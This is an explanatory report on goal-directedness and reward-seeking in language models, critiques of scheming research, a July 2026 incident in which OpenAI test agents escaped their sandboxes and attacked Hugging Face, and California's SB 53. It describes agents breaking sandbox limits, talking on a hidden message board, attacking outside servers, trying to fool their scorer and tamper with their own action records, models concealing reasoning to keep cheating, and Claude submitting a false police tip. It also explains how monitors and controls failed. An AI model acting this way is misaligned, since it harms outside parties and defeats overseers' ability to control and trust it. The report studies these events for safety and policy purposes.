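The reward-seeking test looks for one particular goal. More general measures exist, but each leaves something out.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues measure how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal someone has given it. In their block-building tasks, a model may have to measure the blocks, work out a good combination and carry out the plan. They first test each of these abilities separately and use the results to predict how well the model could do on the whole task. If they predict a tower 100 centimetres high and the model builds one of 75, they count the shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness, because the model had the skill to do better.

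Everitt and colleagues found that most models fell short in this way. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouragement in the prompt made only a moderate difference. The measure corrects for lack of skill. Comparing a model's moves with the best possible ones, as in Arghal and colleagues' mazes, does not do so on its own. Everitt and colleagues' measure, however, covers only goals that the tester has set, so a model might score low because it was persistently pursuing a different goal.

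In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. This turns Carlsmith's standard for planners into a number. Testers can try many possible goals, but they learn little about any goal they leave out. Several goals may also predict the same behaviour equally well.

Researchers can avoid that last difficulty by reversing the grader's supposed preferences, but they must know in advance which goal to suspect. None of these methods can produce a list of a model's goals, so developers would not know how to comply with a law that required them to disclose every emergent goal.

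### The sceptical case

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan, and admirers took this as an invented word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, he found that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teachers had just made. The researchers were sincere, but they relied on striking moments and overlooked their own influence.

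Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on AI. A transcript in which a model lies or threatens someone shows that this can happen, but not how often or under what conditions. People also share the strangest transcripts.

Researchers may also lead the model towards the behaviour they are looking for. In some of the tests in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) told models to achieve a goal at all costs. If a model then deceives its overseers, it may only be following that instruction. It may also be playing a part, since a scenario with an email archive full of convenient secrets resembles fiction.

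Many studies also lacked a proper control condition. For example, a blackmail rate of 50% means little without the rate for the same model in a scenario where blackmail would gain it nothing. Describing a model with words such as "wants" and "schemes" also assumes a theory of its mind that the data do not establish. Summerfield and colleagues do not rule out scheming, but they ask researchers to state a hypothesis, compare conditions and describe behaviour in plainer terms.

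In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) objects to describing AI systems as agents. On this view, agency requires an intention of one's own, a representation of the situation and a conscious decision. Rehak argues that AI systems receive their purposes from outside, and that their surprising behaviour results from design decisions, random factors or errors. Calling them agents, on this account, diverts attention from the companies responsible.

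The argument about agency has little force against a behavioural definition. An o3 checkpoint that breaks its promise when it believes the grader rewards doing so is steering towards an outcome, whether or not it consciously decides to. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its Claude Fable 5 model internally distinguishes environments where cheating is easy from those where it is not, and that altering the model's representation of the grader changes its behaviour. Rehak's point about responsibility still holds, because an unintended goal is the product of a company's training run.

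Later work answers some methodological objections better than others. Betley and colleagues included a good control, since the security-class model was trained on the same code and stayed normal. They also reported rates for both selected questions and questions fixed in advance, and other groups have reproduced the result. Højmark and colleagues reversed the supposed preferences and included pairs of authorities without the grader. Their promise test had about 300 samples per condition. They admit they picked their most striking transcripts, but their conclusions do not depend on those transcripts.

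Leading the model is harder to avoid. Nobody told the o3 checkpoints to please the grader, but they had just been trained on thousands of documents about what graders and leaders like. The promise test forces the model to choose between honesty and success, and MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the cheats in advance. These are reasonable ways to isolate a cause, just as a laboratory may infect cells with a virus they would rarely meet in life, but they don't show how often the behaviour would arise without the researchers' preparations.

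The field's terminology has improved only partly. Defining reward-seeking as behaviour that changes with the model's beliefs about the grader lets a sceptic accept the result without accepting that the model wants anything. But "emergent misalignment" still covers everything from a rude answer to attempted sabotage.

### What safety tests can miss

The two copies of the late o3 checkpoint had practically the same skills, but one broke its promise in 87% of runs and the other in 9%. A capability test of whether the model can deceive a supervisor would give the same result for both. A propensity test that used only one condition could also mislead, because an evaluator who saw only the 9% would conclude that this model usually keeps its promise.

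A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues found a model reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it would score as loyal to users even though it was seeking reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user preferred. Fine-tuning the beliefs into the model, so that the prompt does not reveal them, was meant to reduce this problem.

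Evaluators may miss such cases if they rely on a model's written reasoning. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any mention of it. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

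Training can make the written reasoning still less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on coding tasks. It learned to hide its intention and went on cheating. Google reported a similar effect, found by accident, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to a model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer that did so, even by mistake, could give an evaluator a record that showed much less misbehaviour than had occurred.

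Human testers cannot read everything, so developers increasingly use other models as auditors. These auditors can have the same faults as the models they examine. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they rewarded it for finding behaviours they had planted, it learned to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by including models with nothing to find, which kept false alarms low.

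Rules that ask for propensity tests, as the EU's code of practice does, will therefore need to specify how developers run them. On this evidence, a useful test would examine the model as an agent as well as in chat, and would vary the information it gets about who is scoring it. Developers would report the rate of the tested behaviour in a comparison condition and whether training had penalised the model's written reasoning. If they used an automated auditor, they would have to show that it does not flag harmless models.

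The timing of the test matters too. The trend in o3 appeared across checkpoints that had no safety training and that customers never used. An outside evaluator who received only the released model could not have observed the trend, and a duty to test that began at release would not have required anyone to test those checkpoints.

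## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had deliberately run the models as agents and given them hacking tasks. The agents left the test environment, worked together and entered another company's systems, though OpenAI had not asked them to do any of these things.

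### The test and the intrusion

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

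Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but their sandboxes relied on a shared internal service for installing software. The agents used this service as a message board and used flaws in it to reach the internet. Agents had begun doing both during training runs, about two months before the intrusion.

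| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note on the shared service asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI notices both this and the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but OpenAI lets the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the board, and resumes testing |
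| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

The alert on 27 June was the clearest missed chance. The staff who investigated it found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the service as a message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. They fixed the flaw they had found, but the agents soon found another.

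At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems and copied private code and some private data. Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. It made this public, although California's reporting law did not require disclosure and European rules did not clearly require it. OpenAI also shut down the research model and, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, suspended some of its training.

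### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers could already use, powered the rest.

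OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority found the board. But of the agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to ExploitGym, but METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer for their tasks worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of their effort trying to fool the scorer, including by trying to tamper with the records of their own actions.

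They were wrong about it. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the one they already had, and the attack could not have raised their scores.

Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would manipulate a real person. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which went through with it.

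Some of these findings are less certain than others. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These AI readers made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and METR could not rule out that the readers had lied. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications by the agents under study.

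The headcounts are fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace nearly all the messages they sampled to the agents that wrote them. The evidence about motives is weaker, because it comes from classifications by METR's AI assistants that the investigators did not check in detail. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the assistants classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts.

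OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement in drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

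The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances or how well OpenAI responded. The explanation of the causes therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. However, METR reports that OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended weakness and warned them that they would fail if they used another route.

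### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Comparing the two groups gives

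(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Many of the unsolved tasks may have no proper solution. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. If that estimate is right, models must have "solved" some of the impossible tasks by other routes in earlier tests.

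OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can get, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. The agents rarely gave up, and the test gave them little reason to. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

Training had also rewarded similar shortcuts. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the website offered no way to do this. It took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and was rewarded too. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

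OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it believes the models extended this habit to unapproved channels. During the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI had set out to teach the research model to persist and collaborate, and the attack resulted partly from the model doing so where OpenAI did not want it to.

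OpenAI reached these conclusions by reviewing training records. It does not report training a second copy of the model without the rewarded shortcuts, which would show whether the shortcuts caused the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues made that kind of comparison in their coding-task experiments. Their result makes OpenAI's explanation more believable but does not confirm it for this model.

### How much the harness changed

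After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. OpenAI compared the simple instructions it normally uses when testing research models with the harness and instructions from its products. The product setup could reduce the rate by more than 99%.

OpenAI gives only this ratio, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would attack outside systems under the simple setup. A hundredfold reduction would leave ten. If each agent acted alone, the expected damage would fall by about the same factor. If the agents shared a message board, it might fall by much more or much less. Ten agents might never find one another, so no joint attack would start. But in July a single agent found working Hugging Face passwords and then the first way into the company's servers, and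 hundreds of others followed, so one attacker in 20,000 could be enough if the rest were willing to copy it.

Even so, this is the most useful finding in OpenAI's account for anyone writing rules. Nobody at OpenAI chose the tendency to attack outside systems, but the harness and instructions that someone did choose had a large effect on how often it showed. A regulator would not need to establish where the tendency came from before requiring protective settings wherever a model has access to tools.

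The size of the effect is uncertain. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and writes that the rate "can" drop this far, so a hundredfold reduction may be the best result rather than the usual one. It changed the harness and the instructions together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. OpenAI identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage of its technical report and as Codex, its coding agent, in another. It does not name the model it tested, and it had stopped running the research model by 25 July.

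The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* raises a different objection, that OpenAI tends to confuse treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing the misalignment itself. The distinction matters if someone later runs the same model in another harness, because MacDiarmid and colleagues found that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

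OpenAI had other safeguards that it did not apply to this test. In its products, a second model can review risky actions before an agent carries them out, and OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident, so the July version might have done worse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, as the events of 27 June showed. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

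### Collective agency

The 1,200 agents together ran a campaign against Hugging Face, although none of them had the job of running one. *Collective agency* is goal-directed behaviour that a group produces even though no single member was set up to produce it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists "emergent agency" among the factors that make groups of AI agents risky, and connects it with cases such as collusion between pricing algorithms in the German petrol market.

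Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, offer a way to tell whether a group counts as an agent. They say that a system has *functional agency* if it meets three conditions:

- it can generate actions that serve an objective;
- it can represent how actions lead to outcomes;
- it adapts its behaviour when that relationship changes.

A whole system can meet these conditions to a high degree even if its parts are much simpler. In the smallest example, a person gives a task to one agent, which breaks it up and hands part of it to a second. Each agent chooses only how to reach a goal it received, but the pair has chosen one of its own goals, because the second agent's goal came from the first. As more agents pass on parts of the work, the person's original instruction constrains each new goal less.

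The July incident followed this pattern. OpenAI told the agents to exploit a particular weakness in a program. The agents turned this into obtaining the flag, then convincing the scorer, then finding out how the scorer worked, and finally getting access to Hugging Face. Each step made some sense given the one before, but the last had almost nothing to do with the original instruction. One agent took on the role of coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

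The group also adapted. When one agent showed that it could extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. This is the best evidence that the group had a goal beyond its members' individual goals, since an agent pursuing only its own score would have had no reason to agree.

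There are reasons not to overstate the group's unity. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Some volunteers gave in to pressure, and one was told it had no chance of a good score anyway. OpenAI's collaboration training may have led agents to treat messages from others as instructions. METR thinks the group reached milestones that single agents probably could not have, but it did not run the experiments needed to confirm this. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which a group's behaviour is emergent only if nobody could deduce it from the behaviour of its members. The attack may not meet this test, because the individual agents were already inclined to cheat and to probe their surroundings.

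Sorting cases by whether someone designed the autonomy and the goal is harder when agents act as a group. In the test, someone had designed each agent's autonomy and final goal, although the agent pursued that goal by means nobody had approved. But nobody had designed the group's autonomy or given it a joint project, and OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart. A court deciding whom Hugging Face could sue might therefore see a badly supervised tool or a collective that nobody built, depending on whether it considered a single agent or the group.

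### A security failure, reward hacking or a loss of control

Some specialists treated the incident mainly as a security problem. *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (Hamiel, 2026) urges people in cybersecurity to keep it in perspective. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* focuses on the weaknesses of containers, a common way of isolating programs on a shared computer, but expresses surprise at how well the agents combined several flaws into one attack. Many of OpenAI's remedies are also standard security practice, such as cutting unnecessary network connections and placing several independent barriers around risky work.

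This reading explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Ordinary software does not look for a way out of an insecure sandbox, and these agents had instructions to stick to the assigned weakness.

Reward hacking explains the motive much better. It also fits the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured, except that here the agents formed a false belief about their grader on their own and spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. But a drive for high scores does not easily explain the agents that gave up their own chances to help others. In METR's sample of 100, 21 cited helping their peers or the group as one of their reasons.

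Others saw a warning about losing control of AI. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who called such models "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable". In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the AI critic Gary Marcus expects more such incidents and sees no guarantee against them. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI's framework requires a halt in development.

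OpenAI failed to direct its agents for weeks, and its attempted fix in early July did not last, but it could still shut them down. It began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and Hugging Face had locked the agents out six days earlier. METR found that the agents often thought about getting past automated checks but seldom about hiding from people. The loss of control was serious, but it ended once people noticed it. Agents with the same skills and a reason to avoid people would have had the same week to act before OpenAI found out.

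The security and reward-hacking explanations complement each other. The flaws in the shared service did harm only because the agents tended to cheat, and the cheating would probably have been confined to the test if the service had not had those flaws. OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by correcting either problem, but fixing the flaws was the more certain option because OpenAI knew how to repair software and only partly understood what its training had taught the agents.

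### Later disclosures

Other cases soon showed that the problem was not limited to one model or company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain wrote in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, without having to break out of a sandbox, because the companies had accidentally left them outside one.

In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

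Anthropic's own review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, found that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, much as OpenAI's agents did when they could not solve their tasks. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

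In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. It acted alone and used a public form, without a message board or any hacking. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, October 2026).

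## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required AI developers to report serious incidents. The law covers the danger that a model will escape its developer's control, but after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. Their conclusion depends on how the law defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

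### Which developers SB 53 covers and what they publish

SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a training run of that size. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

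The law's definition of an AI model includes systems that produce outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives", so a regulator does not have to establish whether anyone gave the model its goal. This helps in practice because researchers can measure a model's goals only poorly.

A large frontier developer has to publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework describes the developer's capability thresholds, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. The developer decides what to promise in the framework. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators before the final votes, called this a "very light-touch approach" and noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

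A large developer must follow the framework it publishes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the framework, missing incident report, or materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones, so the penalties give developers a reason to promise little. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

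Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This duty begins when the developer makes the model available to others. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so it did not have to publish a report on it.

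### The definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of the following:

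- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The terms "unsupervised attacks" and "evasion of control" describe what a model does, whether or not anyone designed its goal. They could apply to a hacking agent that a criminal built on a frontier model, or to a test agent that started hacking outsiders by itself. OpenAI's agents carried out unsupervised attacks and evaded control in July, but the damage was far below the law's threshold.

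### Why the July intrusion was not reportable

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

One kind of incident is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or their theft or alteration, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. So even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face, the incident would not have qualified, because nobody was hurt.

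Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is serious for the customers but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The list also includes loss of control of a frontier model, but again only if it causes death or bodily injury. Officials therefore did not need to decide whether OpenAI had lost control, and SB 53 does not define "loss of control".

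The last kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. This kind is the closest match to the July events, because some agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions.

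SB 53 excludes tests meant to provoke deception of the developer, which is narrower than the exclusion KQED described. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking ability. Agents had also started using the hidden message board during training runs, which were not evaluations.

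There was a case for requiring a report from OpenAI, but not a strong one. The agents were mostly trying to fool a test's scorer, which is not clearly the same as subverting the company's monitoring, and METR found that they seldom thought about hiding from people. The state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. When critics objected, a spokesperson for the office said legislators had not meant SB 53 to make AI companies report every cybersecurity problem. But a reporting duty could cover attacks by a developer's own models without covering every data breach at an AI company.

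Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that none of the leading companies had met SB 53's reporting thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the thresholds are so high that no report is due, the state cannot tell from a lack of reports whether developers are obeying the law.

SB 53 covers emergent behaviour by name, as loss of control and evasion, but three of its four kinds of incident must be reported only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe. According to the committee's analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns partly by limiting certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

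The exclusion for evaluations has a better justification. Developers test for deception by trying to provoke it, and they would have a reason to test less if they had to report to the state each time they succeeded. That argument does not apply to deception that appears unexpectedly in a test of something else. Such cases are among the most useful for a regulator to hear about because the developer was not looking for them.

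### Reports on internal use

SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, even if no incident has occurred. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Its framework must also describe how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight.

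This part of the law is the most relevant to emergent goal-directedness. It applies to models that no customer will ever use, and a developer can report a worrying tendency before it causes damage. In principle, it could have covered OpenAI's research model and the o3 checkpoints on which Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking.

The law requires a summary of "any assessment", but the developer's own framework largely determines what the developer assesses and how thoroughly. The assessment also concerns only catastrophic risk, so a summary could leave out a model's tendency to use unapproved channels because the developer does not think that behavior could contribute to 50 deaths.

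OpenAI staff knew about the message board and the agents' internet access by late May, so a summary sent at the end of June could have told the state about both almost two weeks before the July intrusion. But staff saw no need to stop the test after the alert of 27 June, so they would probably not have treated the same behaviour as a catastrophic risk. Even if OpenAI had included the behaviour in the summary, SB 53 would not have given the emergency office power to halt the test.

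Outsiders cannot check the summaries. Developers submit them through the same confidential portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the law exempts both from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internally used models. From 2027, Cal OES will produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents using only anonymised and combined information, but the law does not require it to cover the internal-use summaries. Incident reports can go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

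Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help an attacker. But secrecy also makes the emergency office the only likely reader of a summary, so the office needs staff who can recognise when a summary leaves something out.

Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these staff a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The threshold for protection is also high, so an engineer worried about agents sharing files on an internal server might not have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophe could follow. Legislators also removed protections for contractors before passing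 the bill.

### SB 1047, New York and Illinois

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier tried to pass a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers and a way to shut models down, as Mission Local reports. It would also have prohibited the release of unreasonably risky models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". OpenAI had also opposed the bill.

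After the July intrusion, Wiener said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, argued that SB 1047 would have led to mandatory audits and a duty to take measures against loss of control. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

SB 1047's ban on releasing risky models would have done nothing about a model that stayed inside the company. Its required shutdown capability would have made little difference, because OpenAI could already shut its agents down and did so once it understood what was happening. OpenAI lacked a reliable way to notice the problem and act on it. An auditor might have found that weakness by checking how staff handled security alerts, but a yearly audit could easily have missed agents that had started using the message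 board only two months earlier.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

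| Law | Status | Annual independent audits | Other important duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Yes | Ability to shut models down; no release of unreasonably risky models |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | No | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
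| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Requirements similar to SB 53's |

New York's shorter deadline applies only to incidents that developers have to report. It would not have sped up OpenAI's announcement in July, which came a day after the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The definition of an incident is more important. Under an earlier version of the RAISE Act, a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, was a reportable incident if its behavior gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. That is close to a description of emergent goal-directedness, and it fits the July agents much better than any of California's four categories. The provision may well have been removed by amendment, because New York's final law follows California's approach. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International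 Peace (Singer et al., 2026), describes both New York's and Illinois's frameworks as similar to SB 53 and inspired by it. If New York has also adopted California's categories, an intrusion like July's would go unreported there too.

Illinois's audits could reveal more about emergent behaviour than faster reports would, because an auditor can look at problems that the developer did not consider serious. How much they reveal will depend on what auditors can see. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the July intrusion on the condition that they did not assess the company's safeguards or response. An audit with the same limits would not show whether the developer was following its own rules.

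### OpenAI's request and other proposed changes

OpenAI did not support SB 53 before Newsom signed it. In an August 2025 letter to the governor, OpenAI (2025) recommended that California avoid requirements that duplicated or conflicted with those of similar democratic governments. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law.

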